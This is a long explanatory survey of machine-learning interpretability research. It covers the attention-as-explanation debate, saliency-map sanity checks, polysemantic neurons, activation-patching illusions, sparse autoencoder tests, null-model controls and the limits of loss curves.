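Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values. On SST, the attention weights varied little between seeds. On the diabetes data, the weights for notes without the diagnosis differed considerably between models, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those notes. The differences are still a problem for a clinician looking at such a note, because retraining the same model could produce a different heatmap with the same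 answer.

### Reusing the weights in a simpler model

If attention weights were arbitrary, they should be useless to another model. To test this, Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple classifier that processes each word without access to its neighbours. They fixed its attention weights for each text in advance and trained the rest of the classifier. The table shows the F1 scores, including those for weights from "adversarial" models, which they had trained to attend to different words.

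| Source of the fixed weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| None (the simple model learned its own) | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with weights from the ordinary LSTM than with weights it learned itself. With the ordinary LSTM's weights, it also beat an LSTM with uniform attention on all four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention encodes some measure of each word's importance, whichever model uses it.

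The result shows that the weights are useful for the task, but not that they explain a particular prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heatmap of random words and punctuation marks would also be useful without being faithful. The LSTM had processed the whole text before it set the weights, so the simple model may have received some of the LSTM's conclusion through them.

### Training a whole adversary

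Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without asking whether any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the original model. TVD is the difference between their predictions ŷ, KL is a measure of how far apart their attention weights α are, and λ sets how strongly training rewards the adversary for attending elsewhere. The same parameters had to work for every text, so the adversary had much less freedom than Jain and Wallace's search.

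The adversarial models often performed about as well as the original with very different attention weights. On IMDb, one adversary had an F1 of 0.905, about the same as the original, while its weights had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original's, close to the maximum of 0.69. On SST, the weights could move almost as far with little loss in F1. On diabetes, an adversary with a divergence of 0.646 had an F1 of 0.690, well below the original's 0.775, but one with a divergence of 0.409 matched the original.

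Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that Jain and Wallace's search made the weights seem considerably easier to change than they are. For a review praising the "brilliant and moving performances" in a film, the search put all the attention on one word. The trained adversary could not move the weights as far from the original, and it still gave several words a weight above 0.1.

The adversaries' weights also did badly in the simple classifier on SST and IMDb, where they scored worse than uniform weights. On the anemia dataset they did as well as the original weights, but that adversary differed less from the original model, and the data contain many more positive cases than negative ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter take the poor scores as evidence that the ordinary model had learned something the adversary hadn't about which words are useful.

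### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the same negative prediction. They say that if different heatmaps are compatible with the same output, a viewer can't conclude from any one of them that the model gave that output because it attended to the highlighted words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention can provide one explanation of an output even if it isn't the only one. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the classifier has to reduce them to a single number, so we should expect many sets of weights to produce the same result. But the model computed one particular set, using parameters it had learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace separated the weights from those parameters when they inserted their own, and they concede that the trained attention layer might never have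 produced the inserted weights. An adversary that attends to other tokens is a different model, so it doesn't prove the original heatmap wrong.

Suppose a review calls a film "boring" and "a waste of time", and either phrase alone would have produced a negative prediction. A heatmap that highlights only "boring" shows one real reason but omits the other. Jain and Wallace allow for such cases, though they think a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations. The "was" example is harder to defend. The hidden state at "was" probably carried the review's negative tone from other words. If so, the label on the heatmap is misleading even if the weight is real.

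Whether other possible attention weights matter depends on what the viewer takes a highlighted word to mean. They are irrelevant if the highlight only means that the model gave the word a high weight. But people who ask why a model called a review negative usually want to know what would have changed its answer, and then the alternatives matter a great deal. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it makes sense to require a unique explanation when the explanation is meant to be faithful in this stricter sense. They say their own adversarial models should worry anyone who hopes to find "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights.

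Jain and Wallace's broad warning therefore still holds, but their title, "Attention is not Explanation", overstates it. Attention weights in these models weren't arbitrary, and some of the tasks barely required attention. The dispute leaves Serrano and Smith's removal experiments largely unaffected, because they don't assume that an explanation is unique. Their conclusion requires only that another ranking change the model's answer with fewer removals than ranking by attention weight does.

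### Tasks that depend on attention

Later research suggested that text classification was an unrepresentative task for testing whether attention weights explain a model's output. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues, who found that random weights hardly hurt text classification, but uniform weights badly damaged a translation model. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that an attempt to train Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind of adversary for question answering and natural language inference failed to produce different attention weights.

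Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, repeated the uniform-weights test with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On one natural language inference dataset, uniform weights reduced DistilBERT's accuracy from 77.9% to 59.9%, while an LSTM lost less than one point. On IMDb movie reviews, DistilBERT lost only about one point. So a transformer may depend heavily on attention to compare two sentences and hardly at all to judge whether a review is positive.

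Training can also make a classifier depend more on its attention weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) describes an extra training objective that ties each hidden state more closely to the word at its position. In one comparison on SST, shuffling the weights lowered performance by 5 points for an ordinary model and 18 for a model trained with this objective. The second model's overall performance was less than a point lower than the first's. Its heatmap deserves more trust, but a viewer would have to know how the model was trained to realize this.

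Bibal and colleagues' survey reconciles these positions by task. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) summarises the survey as showing that whether attention can serve as an explanation depends heavily on what the model is doing. The 2024 paper also cites evidence that attention in transformers follows the grammatical structure of sentences, which makes it more suitable for global explanations than for explaining single decisions. It concludes that neither side of the dispute has definitive theoretical support.

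### When the alternatives disagree too

Bastings and Filippova argue for feature attribution methods, which score how much each input word contributed to a prediction. Their argument also applies to critics of attention, who were judging it by how well it matched gradients. This raises the question of why the critics didn't simply use the gradients. Bastings and Filippova accept that attention may suit other goals and users, and they cite a study in which attention trained with human guidance helped people finish a task faster.

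Their advice is harder to follow if the attribution methods contradict one another. Neely and colleagues compared five of them on 500 texts from each of five datasets. The five included LIME, which alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the changes in output, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. On an LSTM, the methods had an average tau of 0.43 with each other and 0.18 with attention, much as Jain and Wallace would have expected. On DistilBERT, they agreed less with each other (an average tau of 0.11) than with attention rollout (0.17), which traces attention weights back through the layers.

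Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement between methods is a poor test of any of them. A ranking of words by importance captures only a small part of what a model does, and several rankings may be equally faithful, but the test assumes that one is ideal. If two words contradict each other, for example, there may be no answer to which is more important. Anyone who insisted on agreement would have to conclude that at most one of the five methods comes close to explaining DistilBERT. This argument weakens the correlation-based case against attention, particularly for transformers, but does not affect the evidence from experiments that remove or replace something.

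Neely, Schouten and colleagues have changed their advice on what to do instead. In 2021 they recommended diagnostic tests of each method. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), they suggested trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the intended use. A content moderator might well prefer an explanation chosen this way, but the procedure selects explanations for how plausible they seem to people, not for how faithfully they reflect the model's reasoning.

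### Highlighted regions that count against the answer

A word can strongly affect a model's output by pushing it away from the answer it gave. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether the inputs with the highest attention weights do this. They removed the word or image region with the highest weight and measured the model's confidence in its original answer. Confidence should fall if the removed part supports the answer, so they counted every rise as a violation. They averaged the results over three removal methods.

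For raw attention, the violation rate was 31% on Yelp reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about images. A randomly chosen region would also raise confidence some of the time, so these rates are easier to judge when compared with another method's. When Liu and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which can be negative, the rates fell to 2%, 3% and 6%.

In one of their examples, a Yelp review praises the "good service" but also contains the words "horrible garbage", and the model classified it as negative. An attention heatmap has to show both phrases as if they pushed in the same direction. Someone who sees "good service" highlighted might guess that the model had missed the sarcasm, when the phrase had counted against the negative rating.

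The usual measures of faithfulness didn't detect these violations. Liu and colleagues think this is because those measures remove many words or regions at once, so an error about the top one goes unnoticed. That is unfortunate because viewers are most likely to remember the darkest patch. Violations also became more common as the researchers added layers to their models, and several methods that had done well on simpler models did worse on transformers.

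### Intervening on attention heads

Recent experiments on transformers, such as Cunningham and Muça Cirone's removal tests and Sadanandan and Behzadan's work on chest X-rays, have mostly confirmed that a raw attention heatmap is a poor guide to which parts of the input mattered. Much of the interest has therefore shifted from looking at individual weights to interfering with whole heads.

Kadem and Zheng describe the basic method, ablation, in which researchers set a head's output to zero and measure how much worse the model does on a task. Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for each of the 144 heads in the smaller BERT model and found that most contributed very little on their own. Those heads still produce a complete heatmap for every input, so someone who picks a head at random will probably be looking at one the model could do without.

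Setting a head's output to zero may disrupt the later layers, because the head may never produce that value in normal use. Many researchers therefore replace the output with its average over a dataset. Others use training to select which heads to remove, by attaching an adjustable switch to each head and penalising the model for keeping heads on.

A head may matter even if removing it has little effect. If two heads do the same job, removing either may change almost nothing, while removing both ruins the model's performance. Later layers can also compensate for a missing head. Kadem and Zheng point out that a head's importance then depends on which other heads are present, so no single number can express it. Some heads also have several unrelated functions, so researchers who find that removing a head damages one task may learn little about what it does in others.

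Bastings and Filippova report a more fundamental objection from Grimsley and colleagues, who argue that a causal explanation requires changing one thing while everything else stays the same. In a neural network, changing attention also changes the later computation. Researchers who intervene on heads in effect use a looser standard, holding the input and parameters fixed, changing the head and treating all later changes as its effect. This seems reasonable for finding out what a head does, as long as the result isn't taken as a full explanation of the model's answer.

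Ablating an attention head removes its values as well as its attention weights, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights shown in a heatmap. To test that effect, researchers have to leave the head in place and replace only its weights. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* did this by giving heads the weights they would have had for "he" while the model read a sentence that said "she".

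Kadem and Zheng also describe recent work in which researchers intervened on selected heads to suppress toxic output or change a text's topic. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, which could come from general damage to the model, because someone who can predict how the output will change and then produce that change must have got something right about the head.

### From a heatmap to a hypothesis

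Researchers can still use attention patterns to choose which heads to test. Kadem and Zheng cite a 2019 study by Clark and colleagues, who found heads in BERT that link verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake", and others that link pronouns to people, such as "her" to "lawyer". If one of the pronoun heads helps the model determine whom "her" refers to, removing it should cause more errors in sentences with pronouns than in sentences without them. Redirecting its attention from "lawyer" to another person should make the model more likely to choose that person. If neither happens, the head may be irrelevant, or another head may perform the same function. Researchers can test the second possibility by removing both heads.

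An attention pattern that recurs across hundreds of sentences is a more promising lead than one from a single striking example. A pattern is also more promising if the model performs worse when its attention is made uniform, as DistilBERT did on natural language inference, and if the same weights appear after training with a different seed. Heatmaps from early layers are easier to connect to particular words because less information has been mixed between words. Attention also seems most informative when a few words determine the output. In Jain and Wallace's diabetes task, the heatmap for a patient with the diagnosis was therefore a much better lead than the heatmap for a patient without it, even though both came from the same model.

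## Other model displays that looked meaningful and misled researchers

Other displays besides attention heatmaps have misled people who know how neural networks work. Researchers call a display or analysis an interpretability illusion when it seems to reveal something about a model but doesn't. In several well-studied cases, they have worked out why the illusion was convincing.

### Saliency maps of randomised networks

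A saliency map colours an image according to how much each part contributed to the model's answer. Many methods start from the gradient of the score for that answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several of these methods on Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They destroyed what the network had learned by replacing its parameters with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. A map that depends on what the network learned should change drastically.

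| Method | What it computes | Result of randomising the network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the score to each pixel | Map changed (pass) |
| GradCAM | Regions of the last convolutional layer that support the answer | Map changed (pass) |
| Guided BackProp | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back | Map hardly changed (fail) |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided BackProp | Map hardly changed (fail) |
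| Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients | Gradients multiplied by pixel values | Bird still visible, but signs scrambled |

The methods in the last row give each pixel a positive or negative score. After the researchers randomized the top layers, the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero, but it stayed high when they ignored the signs. Someone looking at a single-colour map would therefore see much the same bird before and after.

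In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Yet Guided BackProp, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input still highlighted the digit in an image of a handwritten zero. If the images had been CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, a similar heatmap might have convinced a doctor that the model had found the disease.

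Saliency maps can look meaningful even when the model is random, because they pick up edges in the image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides a 3-by-3 filter over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nearby filter results are positive. That pattern stays the same across a uniform area, so the gradient does too, but it changes at an edge, which therefore shows up in the map even if the filter is random. Some maps also multiply the gradient by the pixel values, and a picture of a bird multiplied by random numbers is still a noisy picture of a bird. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced strikingly similar images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that edges also stand out to people, so these maps will tend to match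 what a viewer expects whether or not they reflect the model.

### Objections to the randomisation test

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the test a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. Passing it is therefore only weak evidence for a method. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, passes, but its map for a random network looks like the output of a noisy edge detector.

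The result can also depend on how researchers compare the maps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that for some methods, a similarity score separated the trained network from the random one even though their maps looked very alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises the more basic objection that the choice of task may confound the comparison. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for instance, nearly all the information is in the strokes. Two very different networks might both rely on the strokes, and accurate maps of both would then look alike.

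This objection makes it harder to conclude that a failing method ignores the model altogether. It is less helpful to a developer using Guided BackProp to find faults, because the map still looks about the same for a working network and a broken one. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps from a new image model and found that randomising the weights changed them considerably.

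### A neuron with several meanings

In a language model, a neuron can be a single entry in one of the vectors the model computes. To find out what it represents, researchers often run thousands of sentences through the model and read the ones that give the neuron its highest values. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, using questions from Quora. The top sentences included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles.

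They then repeated the search with other texts, using the same neuron and the same model. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters pulled things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they weren't imagining the patterns. However, they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. A clear pattern is therefore no evidence that a particular neuron has a special role. Across four collections of text, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

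Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes:

- Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the highest-scoring sentences in one have little to do with those in another.
- BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore often neighbours with a shared topic, even if the direction itself has no meaning.
- Some annotators see patterns more readily than others. Two of the six found fewer than 0.6 patterns per direction, while another found 1.6.

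BERT does have some consistent directions. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs that the researchers checked, the word became steadily more or less common in all four collections as the neuron's value rose. Chance alone would produce a steady trend in about 1.7% of pairs in one collection and far fewer in all four. But a list of ten top sentences is a poor way to find these directions.

Even a neuron with one clear meaning may be unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos cite a "sentiment neuron" in a language model and report that removing it barely affected the model's ability to detect sentiment. In their own earlier experiments, they penalised networks during training for having neurons that responded mainly to one class of image. The networks' performance largely held up without such neurons, and in some cases improved.

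### Simplified models that fail on new data

Researchers also try to understand a model by simplifying its vectors, keeping only the few directions in which they vary most and often plotting the result as coloured dots. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model simplified in this way still behaves like the original. The team trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep, and measured how well the models predicted closing brackets. A plot of the second layer's queries and keys, coloured by nesting depth, looked orderly and suggested an algorithm that a programmer might have written.

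The researchers then replaced the queries and keys with their simplified versions. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's almost perfectly on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled unfamiliar structures.

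Another simplification was misleading in the opposite direction. It gave all of a head's attention to the bracket with the highest weight, much like a heatmap that shows only its darkest cell. The simplified model matched the original on most tests but did slightly better on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. The original made mistakes on some of these sequences even when it gave most attention to the correct bracket, apparently because it also gave too much attention to others.

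The four-dimensional version failed because the method keeps whatever varies most in the sample used to compute it. In familiar sequences, much of the variation comes from coarse features, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth. The finer distinctions that the model needs for unfamiliar sequences vary less, so the simplification discards them.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in somewhat larger models trained to predict Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on these predictions to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. But the researchers found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java code. The models were also still small, so the results may not apply to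 today's chatbots.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. Because it intervenes on the model, it should give better evidence than a plot or a list of sentences. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with landmarks. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the output of one component, such as an attention head. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's output with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

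A component's vector usually carries several kinds of information, so researchers may want to patch only one direction within it. If **a** is the vector from the first run, **b** is the one from the second and **v** is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

**b** + (**v**·**a** − **v**·**b**)**v**

This changes **b** only along **v**. To find a suitable **v**, researchers can train a program to search for the direction whose patch best produces the desired change in the output.

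Makelov and colleagues argue that such a search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The units hold x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if something changed it.

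Suppose the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with an input of 5. Patching the third unit changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. If the researchers instead patch along the direction halfway between the first and second units, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. This second patch leaves the third unit unchanged and uses the difference in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

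Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model by giving GPT-2 unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John hands a bottle of milk to someone, so the missing last word should be "Mary". They patched between versions that differed in which name came first. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

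| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| A whole feed-forward layer | -8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing all of the feed-forward layer's activations did not weaken the preference, but replacing them along just one direction nearly halved it. Most of that effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed, though that part had no effect on its own. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch had activated a dormant pathway. They regard the direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, as a genuine success because it worked nearly as well without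 its disconnected part.

### Whether the dormant pathway is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which some of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same check to the third unit of the three-unit network, which alone determines the output. Here too, removing the disconnected part of the direction left only 20% of the effect (in the example above, an output of 1.8 instead of 5), so even the correct explanation would count as an illusion by this standard.

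This happens because changes to different units can cancel out. Raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output the same, so that combination also counts as disconnected. The third unit's direction overlaps with it. Wu and colleagues expect such overlaps to be common in real models and consider them facts about how networks spread information across units. They also object that changing only 4.2% of answers with a patch amounts to finding nothing, and cite a figure of about 85% from their own work on a different model and task. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a low number of flipped answers can be misleading, because several components often share a job and three with an effect this large could together change the answer.

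Wu and colleagues are right that the removal check can't identify an illusion by itself, but there is other evidence. Patching all three hidden units in the small network changes the output to 5, as it should, whereas patching GPT-2's whole feed-forward layer did not weaken its preference for the right name. The layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel each other, a possibility that Makelov and colleagues accept but think unlikely. The distinction hardly matters for changing the model's output, but it matters a great deal for any claim to have found where GPT-2 represents the order of names.

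### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Because single neurons often respond to unrelated things, many researchers now use sparse autoencoders. These are small networks trained to rebuild a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is supposed to represent one feature, such as legal terminology. A second language model reads text that activates the feature, writes a description of it and tries to recognise further examples from that description. The second model's success rate is the feature's interpretability score.

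Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to the Pythia language models and to copies with random parameters. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but they differed more in the smallest models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

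The descriptions of the random models' features may have been accurate. Most of these features responded to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may simply preserve structure already in the text, where any particular word is rare. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens, but the interpretability score did not capture this difference.

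In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools can find features known to exist. They generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 invented features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the vectors. Yet three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9%, while another found only 3 of the 3,200.

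Researchers also trained autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether individual features match known concepts. They did as well at making targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72), so researchers also need a comparison when an edit succeeds. One version could still adjust its directions within a limited range, so it was not fully random.

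The features can also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to break down the model's vectors, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

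### Null models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis falsely detected brain activity related to the people's emotions because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. As a similar control, it proposes that researchers run their whole analysis on a null model, which resembles the real one but lacks the mechanism they hope to find.

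The procedure is simple. The researchers score their explanation of the trained model, then make B randomised copies of the model and score the best explanation that the same method finds for each. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, none of which matches the real model, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper also tests probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal vectors. It compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the probes on the randomised copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomised copies. Much of this information is already in the words themselves,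 and a random network passes some of it on.

Comparing trained layers with random ones can also support a claim that a model has learned something. In a small Pythia model, a probe could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It explained about 45% of the variation using only the vectors that enter the first layer. This fell to about 38% when the vectors were passed through random layers, but the probe did clearly better with the last layers of the trained model than with the random ones. The model had therefore learned something about geography in those layers, though less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

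### Predictions and interventions

Leavitt and Morcos warn that a striking graphic can make people feel strongly that they understand something, whether or not the graphic is accurate. They advise readers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a picture seems. They also argue that researchers should state in advance what result would prove them wrong. To show how to make a claim testable, they start with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN stands for deep neural network), which no experiment could refute because "foundation" is too vague. Predicting that such neurons exist is better, but finding some would be little evidence of whether the network needs them.

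Their strongest version predicts that removing neurons that respond to curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that removing more selective neurons will reduce it more. It also includes a rival hypothesis. If the network represents curves across many neurons, removing a direction that combines them should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons. Researchers could have tested the song-title explanation of neuron 221 in a similar way. Wikipedia has plenty of articles about songs, so the explanation predicts that the Wikipedia sentences that activate the neuron most will also mention song titles. The ones that Bolukbasi and colleagues quote don't.

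Interventions can still give an incomplete answer when one part of a network can stand in for another, as with attention heads that do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two internal units, A and B, which both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so setting only one to 0 changes nothing. One researcher could show that A is enough to explain the output, and another could show the same for B. Forcing either unit to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that both units affect it. In a large network, where backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

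## What a loss curve measures and what its average hides

The loss curve is the main chart on most training dashboards. Each point on it is an average, often over many thousands of predictions for a language model. This average is a good measure of how well the model predicts text, and it often tracks benchmark scores. It is a much weaker guide to when the model learned a particular skill, or how the model will behave on inputs unlike the data used to compute the loss.

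### The average surprise

The loss at each position in a text is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss is the mean over all N tokens:

L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01 to the correct tokens at four positions. With natural logarithms, the losses are 0.11, 0.69, 1.39 and 4.61, and their mean is 1.70. The fourth token accounts for about two-thirds of the total loss.

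Whenever the probability of a correct token doubles, its loss falls by 0.69. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore has the same effect on the chart as a rise from 0.5 to 1.0, although the first rarely changes what the model writes and the second makes it certain of the correct token. The average also gives every token equal weight, so a comma counts as much as the dose in a sentence about a drug.

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A model that gave each one the same probability would have a loss of 10.8, which is roughly where the loss curve of a model with this vocabulary starts. The curve can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict ordinary text perfectly. Its lowest possible value depends on the text and on how the software splits it into tokens. A loss of 2.5 per token can be better than a loss of 2.0 if the tokens are longer. With 5.5 bytes of text per token, a loss of 2.5 is 0.66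 bits per byte, while a loss of 2.0 with 4 bytes per token is 0.72.

### Sudden gains in a smooth line

Suppose a skill matters for 0.5% of tokens, and the model learns it abruptly, so that the loss on those tokens falls from 4.0 to 0.5. The mean loss falls by 0.005 × 3.5, or 0.0175, which is about 1/500 of the height of a chart whose vertical axis runs from 2 to 11. Random variation could easily hide a drop that small. If the losses of individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2, the mean of 10,000 independent tokens varies by about 0.02 by chance.

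Suppose there are 200 such skills, each affecting a different 0.5% of tokens, and the model acquires them one at a time at regular intervals. The mean falls from 4.0 to 0.5 in 200 drops, each too small to see. The chart would look the same if every token had improved gradually. But if the model acquired 40 of the skills at about the same time, the mean would drop by 0.7, which is enough to notice.

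*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes a visible drop of this kind in BERT. When the researchers trained the model from scratch, its loss fell steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps. As the drop began, some attention heads abruptly started to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Shortly afterwards, while the loss was still falling, the model got much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

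To test whether the attention pattern mattered, Chen and colleagues added a loss term that penalized heads for linking related words. Models trained with this penalty never developed the same grasp of complex grammar. Yet their loss also dropped sharply, at around 6,000 steps, apparently because they had found another useful strategy. So a sharp drop is a sign that the model has learned something, but the researchers needed separate grammar tests to find out what.

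Experiments on grokking, a long delay between memorising examples and getting new ones right, showed that a flat curve can also be misleading. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic tables with some entries held back. The networks soon memorised the training entries but did badly on the held-back ones. Long after the networks had memorised the training entries, their accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

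In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network of this kind and worked out the algorithm it used for addition. The parts that carried out the algorithm had formed gradually during the chart's flat stretch, while the loss on held-back data was still high. The sudden drop came partly from the network shedding its memorised answers.

### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

Nanda and colleagues knew which skill they were looking for. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for sudden gains without choosing a skill in advance. They split the loss by token and also by direction in weight space. Grouping tokens only by when their loss falls would not reliably separate skills, because a single token may depend on several skills and the model may learn two unrelated skills at once.

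A network's parameters can be treated as the coordinates of a single point, which training moves step by step. A direction is a fixed mixture of parameter changes, such as raising one parameter by two units for every unit by which another falls. The method, called POLCA, has three stages:

- At intervals during training, the researchers find the directions in which the slope of the loss changes fastest. They discard any direction along which movement raised the average loss over the whole run.
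- For each token and each remaining direction, they estimate how much of the change in that token's loss came from movement in that direction. The estimate is slope × distance + ½ × curvature × distance². With a slope of −0.5, a distance of 0.2 and a curvature of 3, it is −0.10 + 0.06, or −0.04.
- They add up these changes over time, which gives each token one curve per direction, and use software to group curves with similar shapes.

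Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits by position, but no group consisted mainly of carries. POLCA did find such groups. The table compares POLCA with ordinary loss curves and with an older method, Loss Change Allocation, which splits the loss by individual parameter.

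| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a sudden gain after the average had levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss Change Allocation | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |

The 97% is the best result from many groups. POLCA makes a new set of groups for each direction, so it had more chances to get a high score than the ordinary curves. The last column is probably the fairer comparison.

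They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. That group's curve for one direction fell suddenly while its ordinary loss curve stayed smooth.

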